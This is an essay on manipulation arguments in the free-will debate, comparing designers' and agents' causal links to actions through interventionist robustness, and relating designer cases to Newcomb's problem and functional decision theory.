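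According to bypassing views, the difference is that Sally's new values bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess her values critically and decide whether to keep them. A storm or a team of psychologists could bypass those capacities, so these views don't depend on what anybody intended, foresaw or did afterwards. Their defenders also require the change in the person to be significant, to allow for small influences like those in Mele's example of Carl. Carl has resolved to give up snacks for six months but has a few resistible urges a day. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him about one more a day, and Carl gives in to about 5 per cent of these extra urges. His responsibility for eating a biscuit hardly seems to depend on whether the urge came from a message or arose normally.

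Diana couldn't have bypassed Ernie's capacities when she made the zygote, because he didn't have any yet, so anyone who thinks he is unfree needs another explanation. Manipulator-focused views say he is unfree because he is subject to Diana's will. Waller's principle about effective intentions is one such view. Eric Barnes proposes that a person is fully free only if, in circumstances close to the actual ones, he can act on an idea that his community hasn't communicated to him. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community, but De Marco and Cyr find it unclear how she communicates anything by making a zygote. Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool. Typical signs of this are that Diana secretly ensures that he acts as he does, has an interest in his doing so, and could have made him act differently if she had wanted to, while he has no such influence over her. All three accounts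 allow a manipulator to undermine an agent's freedom without continuing to intervene.

These views already have trouble with the storm cases, and De Marco and Cyr add cases in which a manipulator's plan goes wrong. In one, Sally kills George, as the psychologists intended, and then kills another neighbour, Henry, because he saw her getting rid of the body. The psychologists didn't intend the second murder and couldn't have foreseen it. In another case, they botch the operation and Sally kills Henry instead of George. In a third, they go to the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. Anyone who excuses Sally in the original story will probably excuse her in these cases too. Waller and Barnes can't explain why, because nobody intended Sally to commit these murders, and Herdova's list of signs gives uncertain results.

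The murder of Henry as a witness is also evidence about foresight. The psychologists foresaw only that Sally would kill George, yet she seems equally excused for both murders. De Marco and Cyr's story of an inexperienced neurosurgeon provides similar evidence. On his first attempt, he turns a gentle woman called Nelida into a murderer by pure luck. Most of his later patients die, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Nelida seems no more responsible than Sally, although her surgeon couldn't reliably predict what his operation would do.

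De Marco and Cyr think that every existing view has some counterintuitive result, and they don't claim that manipulator-focused views are bound to fail. Bypassing views, for example, handle all these botched and lucky operations but not the case of Ernie. Xiaofei Liu has argued that cases in which a natural force changes someone actually favour manipulator-focused views. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco concludes that these cases give a defender of bypassing views no reason to switch.

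Bypassing views have the advantage of identifying something Sally herself has lost. She had no say in the replacement of her values, so she lost a kind of control over them that she had the night before. She still controls her movements and even her plans, since she plans and carries out the murder competently. Ernie never lost any comparable control over his values, and as an adult he can assess them as well as anyone else can.

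### The attentive programmer

Susan Wolf describes an android with an attentive programmer and judges it unfree because of its programming. The views above give different results depending on whether the programmer is attentive only when setting up the android or also while it acts.

Suppose the designer watches the android deliberate and, whenever it is about to reach a conclusion she dislikes, changes how much weight it gives each reason. She is then a rival controller of the kind that worries Dennett, and by Buckareff's reasoning the android no longer guides its own decisions. Defenders of bypassing views can also object if the android could already assess its own values and her changes are large enough.

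Now suppose that the programmer watches the android just as closely but never needs to adjust anything. She resembles Black, and the android resembles Jones, whom many people consider responsible. De Marco and Cyr suggest that Yaffe could avoid excusing Jones by requiring that a manipulator actually intervened. This wouldn't settle the android's case, because its programmer did intervene when she wrote the program. She can also still correct the android, so on Yaffe's view fewer lives are open to it than if she were gone. Buckareff's argument gives no clear reason to deny the android's agency, since none of its decisions pass through her.

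Finally, suppose the programmer attended to the android only while writing its program, foresaw everything it would do, and then retired. She can no longer correct it, and it had no capacities for her to bypass when she wrote the program. Waller would still blame the android less for any act its programmer effectively intended. Wolf would presumably still judge it unfree, because the program is the same as when the programmer was standing by. But then Wolf's argument doesn't depend on the programmer's attentiveness, and an android with an identical program that nobody had attended to would be just as unfree.

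## Does the designer or the agent have the stronger causal link to the action?

An android and its retired programmer both help cause what the android does. But some causes produce their effects more dependably than others, and several philosophers have used this difference to answer the manipulation argument. If a designer's link to an act were more dependable than the agent's own, the complaint that control has passed from the agent to the designer would have a fairly exact meaning.

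### Robust and sensitive links

These replies rely on interventionism, the theory that one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces the theory to the common-sense idea that people could use causal relationships to manipulate things. Turning the thermostat's dial changes the hut's temperature, but turning the wall clock's hands doesn't, so only the dial is a cause of the temperature.

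Causal links hold only under certain background conditions. Pulling a trigger, for example, won't fire a gun if rain has corroded the mechanism. *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (Usher 2018) builds on James Woodward's point that some links survive changes in these conditions much better than others. A shot in the heart has a robust link to death because it kills in almost any circumstances, while a shot in the leg has a sensitive link because it kills only if no emergency help is available.

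Usher measures robustness by holding the action fixed, varying the circumstances slightly, and taking the fraction of cases in which the effect still occurs. Suppose A wants B dead. If A lets B escape through a jungle where one traveller in ten dies, and B dies there, A seems less responsible than if he had shot B in the heart. If A keeps shooting until he is satisfied that B is dead, he seems more responsible than if he had fired once. The measure is close to Shepherd's success rate, but Usher also uses it to compare two parties who both contributed to one act.

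A causal link can be robust even if nobody can correct the action once it has begun. Usher compares a free kick that curls round a defensive wall with one that bounces off the wall into the goal. The curling kick would still have gone in if the defenders had stood a little differently. So a designer who acts once and leaves can still have a robust link to the result. For example, a builder who installs a thermostat and goes home has a robust link to the hut's being warm, even if she never saw a forecast.

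### The strongest source

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed in 2017 that the causal source of an event is whichever variable has the strongest link to it. They hold that an agent can be free and fully responsible for an act only if its source lies in her own psychology, in the capacities that compatibilists think freedom requires. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, distinguish two tests of strength in this proposal:

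- **Reliability:** with the background held fixed, the link predicts the effect under a wide range of interventions on the cause.
- **Stability:** the link continues to predict the effect under a wide range of changes in the background.

A dial that sets the temperature correctly anywhere between 5 and 25 degrees has a more reliable link than one that jams above 20. A dial that works in frost and in heatwaves has a more stable link than one that works only in mild weather. A variable is the source only if its link is at least as reliable and as stable as that of every other cause.

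Deery and Nahmias apply this to a version of Diana's story. Danny, who was conceived normally, finds a wallet containing $500, thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny lives the same life, except that Diana assembled his zygote so that he would keep the money. Danny would also have kept it if it had been snowing or if the wallet had been a different colour, but not if a police officer had appeared. Manny's decision is linked to his theft in the same way. But Deery and Nahmias argue that Diana's link to the theft is stronger, because she could ensure it under almost any change of background, and so she, rather than Manny, is its source.

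Torek, in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, recounts an example in which a man's sister rings with exciting news just before he reaches the wallet. The ordinary man would take the call and be too distracted to notice the wallet. Diana would have foreseen the call and arranged for the man she designed to turn off his phone earlier in the day. Manny's decision and Diana's are equally reliable, so the case for calling her the source depends entirely on her link to the action being more stable.

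### The earliest source

On Usher's view, an agent is responsible for an effect if she is the earliest, not necessarily the strongest, source of robust causation over it, through an action that serves her long-term interests. Her link to the effect is normally robust because she has what he calls teleological control, the ability to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. A driver turning right has this ability if she could steer around something in the road and still reach the street on the right. She doesn't need to be able to turn left, or to be someone who would turn left if she had a good reason. Teleological control isn't enough for responsibility, since a man who kills because he hears voices may pursue his victim very effectively and still not be responsible.

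Usher uses dynamical systems theory to decide where to stop tracing responsibility back in time. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. At a bifurcation, a tiny difference can change which way the system goes. In Usher's simulation of a chase, the prey changes direction at random times while a faster predator keeps heading towards it. The prey took a different path in each of twenty runs, but the distance between them always shrank to zero. A person with a settled intention is like the predator because she can reach her goal by many routes. Before she formed that intention, small differences in her mood or upbringing might have led her to form a different one, so no earlier event robustly explains her act, and Usher stops tracing responsibility at her.

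When an agent is manipulated, the robust causal link to the action can extend back to the manipulator. Usher uses an older version of Pereboom's cases, in which neuroscientists adjust Professor Plum's reasoning by radio from birth. They could keep him selfish whatever happened to him, so they share responsibility for the murder. In another case, Plum's community trains him strictly but has less control over him. In the ordinary case, Plum himself is the earliest robust source of what he does. Usher therefore agrees with Pereboom that the series has no sharp border, but he thinks Plum's responsibility increases along it instead of being absent throughout.

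Deery and Nahmias agree with Usher about Plum but not about Diana. Usher argues that Diana based her prediction on the actual state of the world, so she ensures Ernie's theft only in the actual world. If it had rained on the day of the theft, she could not have responded, because she had finished her work thirty years earlier. Usher concludes that Ernie is responsible for what he does. Usher adds that Ernie might be less responsible if Diana had programmed him instead of relying on prediction, giving his values a bias that would have persisted in other circumstances.

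Tierney and Glick reply that Usher confuses a change in the background with an intervention. To test stability, we should imagine a world in which it rains that day and ask whether Diana's decision still predicts the theft. They think it does, because she would have carried out her plan somewhat differently in that world.

The two sides imagine the rain differently. In a deterministic world, it could have rained that day only if the past had been different or a miracle had broken the laws of nature. If the past had been different, Diana could have predicted the rain and assembled a different zygote. If a miracle had brought the rain after she had finished, it would have been too late for her to change the zygote. Usher measures how strongly the action is linked to what Diana did, while Tierney and Glick measure how strongly it is linked to her purpose, which she could have achieved by doing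 something else.

### Ten possible days

An example separates the designer's causal link to an action from the agent's. Diana wants Ernie to post a particular letter on a particular day thirty years from now. She calculates one sequence of events that leads from a zygote to Ernie posting the letter, and assembles the zygote that will follow it. On the day, the weather is dry, the roads are open, and Ernie posts the letter.

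We compare the day with nine other ways it might have gone, each of which requires a slightly different past. We assume that with any of these pasts, the same zygote would have grown into a man who never wanted to post the letter. This assumption determines the results for the Diana who calculated one route. For Ernie's own results, we give him the aim of posting the letter on each of the ten days and see whether he manages it. The last column shows the results for a Diana who would have changed her plan to suit each past.

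| The day | Diana, with one calculated route | Ernie, once he has the aim | Diana, if she would replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, roads open (actual) | Posted | Posted | Posted |
| Heavy rain | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| Snow | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| Main road closed | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| No buses | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| A friend rings as he leaves | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
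| Nearest postbox out of use | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| His bicycle has a flat tyre | Not posted | Posted | Posted |
| Flood cuts off his street | Not posted | Not posted | Posted |
| He is in bed with a fever | Not posted | Not posted | Posted |
| **Total** | **1** | **8** | **10** |

Ernie can take an umbrella, walk, or find another postbox, but the flood and the fever stop him. The Diana who replans would have got around these two obstacles by creating a man who chose to live on higher ground, or one with better resistance to the illness.

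The Diana who calculated one route foresaw the course perfectly and scores 1. She would also score 1 if she had picked the same zygote at random, just as the timer scored the same whether its builder had calculated the list or guessed it. So foresight alone gives her only a fragile link to the act. The replanning Diana scores 10 because she would have done something different on each of the other days. She needs foresight to know what to change, but a Diana who foresaw nothing might do nearly as well by watching Ernie and stepping in whenever he went off course.

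Ernie scores 8 on the stability test whichever Diana designs him. The first Diana scores 1 and the replanning Diana scores 10, so Ernie outscores only the first. Yet both Dianas assemble the same zygote in the actual course of events, and Ernie then does the same things for the same reasons. If an agent lost control whenever a designer scored higher, Ernie could lose control without any change in what he can do.

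Usher's rule is that when somebody else controls an agent's goals, the agent's responsibility depends on the difference between the control she exercises and the control that person has over her. Ernie's control is 8 and the first Diana's is 1, so the difference is 7. The replanning Diana's control is 10, which makes the difference −2, so the rule can't be plain subtraction. (Usher leaves readers to decide whether a goddess who ensures events in other possible worlds makes sense.) Whatever the right formula is, it measures Ernie's responsibility and doesn't reduce his own control, since he can still find another postbox.

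A third Diana might act only once but make an Ernie who would want to post the letter whatever his past had been. The letter would then reach the box on the eight days when he can manage it, so she would score 8. If he wanted to post it on only five of those days, she would score 5. In general, a designer who acts once and brings about the action only through the agent's pursuit of his aim can't have a more robust link to it than he has. Her plan succeeds only on days when he has the aim and achieves it, and those can't outnumber the days when he would achieve it if he had it. For a more robust link than Ernie's, she has to be ready to vary what she does.

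Deery and Nahmias say that parties who tie may share responsibility equally. If the third Diana and Ernie tie at 8, her whole score is due to his ability to cope with snow and closed roads.

Like Shepherd's success rates, these totals depend on which circumstances we count. If we count only the actual day, the flood and the fever, Ernie and the first Diana each score 1 out of 3. The totals also depend on which variables we compare. Diana scores 1 if the variable is her assembling this zygote, but 10 if it is her being determined to get the letter posted.

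Ernie's score also depends on where we start. Usher starts once Ernie has the aim; if we started from his birth, his score would be no better than the first Diana's. Usher's reason is that a slight difference might have led someone torn between two options to choose the other one, but we don't usually hold her any less responsible for what she then does. This is a sensible reason, though starting from the aim gives Ernie an advantage over a designer whose score starts thirty years earlier. The best defence of this starting point is that Ernie can still adjust to the day's circumstances once he has the aim, unlike a designer who has finished.

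### The boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that one person's decision can be more reliably linked to an action while another's is more stably linked. A mafia boss decides to have an enemy killed and hires an assassin, who decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision seems more reliably linked to the murder, because she could have chosen other methods and days, while the boss could decide only whether to hire someone and whom. The boss's decision seems more stably linked, because an assassin killing for fun might stay at home if it rained, but one with orders would go out, and if she failed the boss could hire another.

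If the source has to do at least as well as every rival on both tests, this murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it. Tierney and Glick consider several ways out:

- If winning on either test is enough, the boss and the assassin both count as sources. But Manny ties with Diana on reliability, so he also counts, and Deery and Nahmias lose their difference between him and Danny.
- If reliability takes priority, the boss escapes blame.
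- If stability takes priority, the assassin escapes blame. So might a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole, provided that the pothole would have led to a crash under a wider range of conditions than his distraction would.
- If being a source comes in degrees, everyone involved in the murder can be responsible to some degree. But Manny's decision is linked to his theft exactly as Danny's is, so the two are equally responsible.

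One could still separate Manny from Danny by requiring everybody's shares to add up to 1, so that Diana's large share would leave Manny with little. Tierney and Glick answer that any additional cause, however small its contribution, would then reduce an agent's share. They also cite Michael Zimmerman's argument that several people can each be fully responsible for something they did together, and experiments by David Lagnado and colleagues in which people's ratings of responsibility didn't follow this rule.

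A defender might say that the boss's order is one of the assassin's reasons, so it should count as part of her decision. Her causal link would then be at least as stable as the boss's and more reliable, and the boss would again escape blame. Tierney and Glick accept that other ways of arranging the variables may give sensible results. But anyone who uses a theory of responsibility to choose the arrangement can't then use the result to show who is responsible.

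The boss and the assassin are an imperfect example. Tierney and Glick admit that it is hard to say how many values a decision can take, and a boss who gave detailed orders might match the assassin's range. The argument from degrees is stronger because it relies only on a claim Deery and Nahmias accept, that Manny's links to his act are the same as Danny's. Anything Manny lacks must then come from the comparison with Diana, and it is hard to see how another person's more stable link could make him worse at guiding his own actions.

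Tierney and Glick conclude that the ranking shows where intervening would be most effective. Filling the pothole might be the best way to prevent another crash, even though the driver is to blame for this one. Likewise, someone who wanted to stop the letter from being posted would do better to persuade the replanning Diana to drop her plan than to close Ernie's road.

### Does a powerful designer usurp the agent's control?

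Torek also doubts that only one person can be responsible for an action. When several people work together towards a goal, he says, this usually doesn't reduce the responsibility of any of them. He still thinks that Diana "usurps" Ernie's control, because her control over the theft is very strong and doesn't depend on the details of his deliberation. If Ernie had been going to deliberate differently, she could have used another motive to get him to steal.

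This is true only of a Diana who would have replanned. If Ernie had deliberated differently after the first Diana had finished, her plan would have failed. Whichever motive the replanning Diana used, Ernie would still have had to weigh it and act on it. She may well have more power than he does over whether the theft occurs, but she exercises it through his ability to carry out a decision, so her success is no evidence that he lacks that ability.

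Torek doesn't think that the distant past takes away anyone's control in this way. He argues that, on our best theories of physics, one can calculate the past from the present as well as the future. So if an ordinary man had acted differently, the world thirty years earlier would have differed in its microscopic details too. Torek compares this with Alice, who leaves for work at 8 o'clock. If she had left a second earlier, a different snowflake would have blown off an Antarctic ice shelf two weeks later. Nobody would conclude from her lack of control over snowflakes that she has no control over when she leaves the house.

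The argument weakens the idea that the past is fixed no matter what people do. It doesn't show that anyone has power over the past, and Torek accepts that the man doesn't cause the earlier state of the world. An incompatibilist could therefore reply that the man still has no control over it.

In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias raise a different difficulty by questioning whether Diana could foresee the theft at all. Suppose someone sets up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will switch on a sign 500 seconds after the first one falls. Just as she topples the first one, a flare leaves the sun, and its radiation reaches the earth in time to disable the switch. Even if the universe is deterministic, she couldn't have known about the flare when she started, because no information travels faster than light. To predict what a man will do in thirty years, Diana would need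 to know about everything up to thirty light-years away that could affect him by then, and information about most of it couldn't have reached her.

Deery and Nahmias conclude that even if our universe is deterministic, the manipulation argument can't show that determinism rules out human free will, because nobody in it could do what Diana does. A defender could answer that the story only has to be conceivable. But the point still affects which designers could exist. In a universe like ours, a designer who wanted to be sure of an act decades ahead couldn't rely on one route calculated in advance. She would have to keep watching and correcting, or make an agent who could reach the goal through circumstances she hadn't foreseen, and that agent would need a good deal of control of his own.

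### Can both have control?

Deery and Nahmias need to rank the designer's and the agent's causal links to the act because they want to find its source. Someone who only wants to know whether Ernie has control may not need a ranking. Benson-Tilsen holds that, unless somebody shows otherwise, control is neither conserved nor interchangeable. If two people throw rocks at a window at the same moment, both cause it to break, and neither is less of a cause because of the other. An agent's goal determines the direction of its effect on the world, and its way of making decisions determines how far it gets, so more of one can't replace the other.

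He also describes how control passes along a chain of controllers. A general gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates, and the general controls the privates by controlling how the commander controls them. However, the general doesn't always control what comes later. A programmer who makes code run faster without changing its results affects the code but doesn't thereby control what people use it for.

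Delegation is a special case in which one party sets the standard that another will apply. One of Benson-Tilsen's examples is setting the target of a simple feedback system, as the builder does when she turns the thermostat's dial to 19. He notes that delegating is pointless unless the delegate is better than the delegator at something. The builder delegates to the thermostat because it can respond to the temperature at three in the morning and she can't. Installing it would defeat that purpose if doing so transferred the thermostat's control to her.

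Benson-Tilsen states non-conservation as a default, with a brief illustration rather than an extended argument, and it has exceptions. If two thermostats are set to different temperatures, and one runs a heater while the other runs a cooler, they will work against each other, and the more powerful device may leave the other with no influence on the room. A designer could do the same to her agent. Suppose Ernie wanted to burn the letter instead of posting it. If Diana had been gone for thirty years, as in the first version of the case, he could do it on most of the ten days. If she were still watching and would put out any match he struck, he could never do it, so her presence would reduce his control over what happens to the letter.

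We can detect this loss by comparing how often Ernie succeeds with and without the designer. We don't need to know how often she would succeed herself. A designer can succeed more often than her agent without reducing his control, as a general may be more likely to take a town than any one of his officers. She can also succeed less often than her agent and still greatly reduce his control, as a clumsy saboteur may do.

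### How people judge such cases

Even if a ranking isn't needed, many readers feel that Diana's part in the theft takes away from Ernie's. This may partly come from how people decide what caused what. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, contrasts two features that might lead people to call something a cause: dependence, meaning that the effect wouldn't have happened without the cause, and a physical connection, such as contact or a transfer of force. Suppose a bystander accidentally trips a bodyguard who was about to stop a bullet. The victim's death depends on the bystander, but no physical process runs from him to the victim.

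Lombrozo ran two sets of experiments that separated these features, using events that involved people, artefacts and biological traits. She also varied whether participants thought of the events in terms of goals and functions or in terms of mechanisms. Their causal judgements followed dependence and were relatively little affected by physical connections when they thought in terms of goals, but both features affected their judgements when they thought in terms of mechanisms.

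Lombrozo's result may help explain the effect of Diana's story. Since Diana acts for a purpose, readers probably think of the theft in terms of her goal. They then notice that the theft depended on her, and the long chain of physical causes running through Ernie's childhood does little to weaken their impression that she caused it. The unplanned theft depends just as much on events thirty years earlier, but nobody was aiming at anything, so those events seem like mere mechanism. Lombrozo wasn't testing this kind of story, and the explanation concerns how people react to the case, not how Ernie works.

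Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) and Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) studied judgements about manipulators more directly. When a manipulator got somebody to do what she intended, participants tended to judge that she had caused the act and was responsible for it, or at least that she was more responsible for it and more its cause than the person who did it. They made this judgement less strongly, or not at all, when she caused the same act without intending it. Usher cites Murray and Lombrozo's work to support his view that manipulation reduces responsibility by degrees. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* cites it in connection with the view that people are not responsible for acts that someone else intentionally caused them to perform.

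The results fit a theory based on robustness, because someone who intends an act will usually adjust her efforts to bring it about. They also fit Waller's view that the manipulator's intention itself reduces the agent's blame. An experiment could test between these explanations by comparing a manipulator who has only one attempt with one who would have tried again after a failure. Both would intend the act and succeed the first time. If participants judged the two manipulated agents alike, intention would seem to matter more than robustness.

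Other experiments that Lombrozo reviews suggest caution about inferring control from causal judgements. In one by Barbara Spellman and Alexandra Kincannon, two people independently shoot the same enemy at the same time. Participants rated both as causes, whether either shot alone would have been fatal or both were needed. They gave each gunman a higher rating, and a longer sentence, when either shot would have been fatal, even though the victim would then have died without that gunman's shot. So people don't seem to divide a fixed amount of causation between the parties, and a high rating for a designer needn't mean that they think the agent contributed less.

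The results can also vary between studies of similar cases. In one study, participants read about someone who removes a barrier in front of a train, which then knocks over a house of cards. On average, they rated this person as a cause at over 6 on a 7-point scale. In another, two people try to remove a barrier so that a marble can hit a coin and make it land heads. Most participants said that neither person caused the result, even though one of them had removed the barrier. Lombrozo notes that only the second study included a rival making the same attempt, and that the two studies collected judgements in different ways. A designer who sets something going and leaves is a bit like the person who removes a barrier, so whether people call her the cause may also depend on such details.

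Causal judgements can reflect disapproval as well. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a computer that crashes because two people log on, one of them without permission. The crash required both logins, but participants judged the person without permission more causally responsible. Readers who think Diana had no business planning a man's life might similarly assign her more of the causal responsibility for his theft. Their disapproval may be justified, but it doesn't change how many of the ten days Ernie could cope with.

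## If a designer chose an agent for what it would do, which of them settles the action?

Comparing causal links treats the designer as one cause of the agent's actions. But when a designer picks an agent because of how it would act, how it would act also helps explain her choice. Starting with a forecaster who designs nothing helps show whether the action depends on the choice or the choice on the action.

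### Forecasts without design

The onlooker on the ridge is such a forecaster. Her forecast is correct because of what the thermostat will do, but it doesn't make the thermostat do it.

Theologians have long worried about a forecaster who can't be wrong. If God has always known that Ernie will post a letter today, it can seem that Ernie has to post it. In its simplest form, this argument confuses two claims:

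- Necessarily, if someone foresees that Ernie will post the letter, he will post it.
- If someone foresees that Ernie will post the letter, he will post it necessarily.

The first claim is true, but it doesn't imply the second, which would make the act unavoidable. It is necessarily true that if Ernie is a bachelor, he is unmarried, but he could have married. Boethius drew much the same distinction in the sixth century.

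A better version of the argument relies on the past being fixed. Suppose an infallible being believed thirty years ago that Ernie would post the letter today. Nobody can do anything about that belief now, and the belief guarantees the act, so it seems nobody can do anything about the act either. One traditional reply is that whether the old belief was correct depends partly on what Ernie does today, so this fact about the past isn't fixed independently of him. Decision theorists similarly disagree about which facts people should treat as fixed when they choose, although the predictors in their examples needn't be infallible.

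It matters how a prediction is connected to the act. *Decision and foreknowledge* discusses a prophet whose prophecies are generally accurate and generally caused by the events they are about. The onlooker bases her prediction on the weather forecast and the wiring diagram, not on the evening itself, and the weather and the wiring also make the heater come on. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is like the onlooker, except that she acts on her prediction.

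### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has been right 99 per cent of the time in similar cases, and she has since left.

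| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, an approach that *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* credits to Richard Jeffrey. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and assume it is the same whichever act the agent performs. The expected winnings are then

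- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

If p is the predictor's accuracy, taking one box is better when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. So p must be greater than 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05 per cent, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 99 per cent accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000.

Causal decision theory recommends the act that would have the best effects. The agent can't affect what is already in the opaque box, so she should assign the same probability q to its being full whichever act she considers. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000, whatever q is and however accurate the predictor is.

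Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, on which an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They compare the agent and an accurate predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will display 7336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A predictor who models how the agent decides similarly computes her answer in advance. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she should also imagine that the predictor foresaw it. At 99 per cent accuracy, this gives the same expected payoffs as the evidential calculation, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

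Functional and evidential decision theory disagree when a correlation between an act and an outcome doesn't come from anyone's model of the agent. In another example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives most of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard evidential view, an agent who would enjoy smoking should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Causal and functional theorists say she should smoke. The lesion causes cancer without computing anyone's decision, so it isn't like a second calculator running the same calculation.

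Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide. They add that before the prediction, a causal theorist would gladly bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to put in the million. In the smoking lesion problem, she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't protect her from cancer. The two problems therefore differ even on causal grounds, but this doesn't show that she should take one box after the predictor has left, when binding herself would come too late.

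### A designer with two blueprints

The forum post *You're in Newcomb's Box* replaces the predictor with a designer. Prometheus, the god of foresight, looks through blueprints for human embryos. He creates the ones that he guesses will grow into people who take only Box B in a certain situation, and files the others away. You learn that he created you, and find yourself in that situation. Box A and Box B each contain $100, and you may take both or only Box B.

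Suppose Prometheus has two blueprints, one for Ida and one for Otto, and will create at most one of them. He never changes what he is looking for, and for now we assume that his guesses are always right.

| What Ida would take | What Otto would take | Whom Prometheus creates |
|---|---|---|
| Box B only | Both boxes | Ida |
| Both boxes | Box B only | Otto |
| Box B only | Box B only | Either |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Neither |

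His aim is the same in every row, so the differences in the last column come entirely from what the candidates would do. He bases his decision on what they would do, and what Ida would take if she existed doesn't depend on whether he creates her.

With thousands of blueprints, Prometheus could be almost certain of finding one for someone who would take only Box B. He could then settle beforehand that whoever faces the boxes will leave Box A behind. But he wouldn't settle what the person built from any particular blueprint would do, just as someone who searches a list for a prime number decides which number to pick but doesn't make it prime.

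If Prometheus draws the blueprints himself, he also chooses how each agent will make decisions. He might fill one blueprint with nothing but the instruction "take Box B". He has then worked out the act and written it down, as the builder did with the timer, and the agent has nothing left to work out. If the blueprint instead describes someone who will look at the boxes, consider what she wants and choose, Prometheus has to follow her reasoning to find out what she will choose. He settles that an agent with this way of deciding will exist, but her way of deciding settles which boxes she takes. Diana's choice of zygote works the same way, although she also had to calculate thirty years of circumstances.

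So a designer can select an act without deciding on it. Ida wouldn't have taken Box B if Prometheus hadn't created her, but that doesn't show that he settles the act, because the same is true of everything else she does, including things he never thought about. His special connection with this act is that he created her because of it, which is a fact about how the act influenced him.

### Does Ida's decision help to explain her existence?

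It is correct to say that Ida exists because she was going to take only Box B, though this seems to explain an earlier event by a later one. The post compares it with saying that a knife has a handle so that people can hold it without cutting themselves. That is short for saying that a maker expected people to hold the knife and shaped it accordingly, so everything that caused the handle came before it. Likewise, the cause of Ida's creation was Prometheus's forecast, not her reaching for the box decades later.

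On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, however, Prometheus predicted what Ida would take by working through her decision procedure, or something that gives the same answers. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* makes the general point that if a predictor runs a model of your decision procedure, then whatever you decide, the model "decided" it too, before the predictor acted. If Ida's procedure had led to taking both boxes, it would have done so in Prometheus's calculation as well, and he would not have created her. Her procedure therefore helps to explain both what she takes and why she exists.

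This reasoning has a surprising consequence that is easier to see in a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put the million in one of them only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other on seeing that both are full. The agent sees the million. Causal and evidential theorists tell her to take both boxes, since she already knows the million is there and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell her to leave the $1,000, because an agent whose procedure led to taking it would usually have found the other box empty. Ida is in a similar position, since she can see that she exists much as the other agent can see the million.

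Does Ida therefore control whether Prometheus creates her? Joe Carlsmith suggests in an essay that such dependence is a strange kind of control. For example, if you had a perfect copy light-years away, you could get words written on its whiteboard by writing them on your own. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Nate Soares replies that this seems like magic only if "you" refers to a single body. If two bodies run exactly the same mind on the same inputs, he says, you are both of them, so it is no surprise that both write what you write.

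Soares distinguishes a person from her "decision algorithm" in cases where only a way of deciding is shared. He imagines a predictor who can tell whether someone will take one box but can't tell what she would draw on a whiteboard. The predictor has reproduced only a small part of her, so Soares says her algorithm influenced the prediction but she didn't. He adds that you can't control anything that happened before you, or your algorithm, first ran somewhere.

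By this standard, Ida's decision algorithm first ran when Prometheus worked through her blueprint, so it could influence his decision to create her. Ida herself, with her memories and her taste in drawings, did not yet exist and had no influence on him. Carlsmith asks whether it isn't people who control what their algorithms output. Soares replies that in his own case it is the other way round, though he allows that someone who is still torn about which decision theory to follow has much more personal influence over the choice. Carlsmith suspects that they are mostly debating the best way to talk, which seems fair, since they agree about what depends on what and differ over whether to call it the person's control.

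The dependence also requires Prometheus to have foreseen the act by working through Ida's reasoning. He might instead have merely noticed that red-haired people tend to leave Box A behind, and picked Ida's blueprint for her hair. Her hair would then be like the lesion, and a functional theorist would have no reason to say that her decision had any bearing on her creation.

### The causal theorist's answer

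A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this and still deny that Ida has any control over her creation. Prometheus had finished before she existed. When she considers taking both boxes, she should hold fixed everything that act wouldn't cause, including her existence. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same argument about a man who faces a reliable blackmailer and can avoid ruin by paying $1. Functional decision theorists tell him not to pay, because blackmailers tend not to blackmail people who don't pay. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

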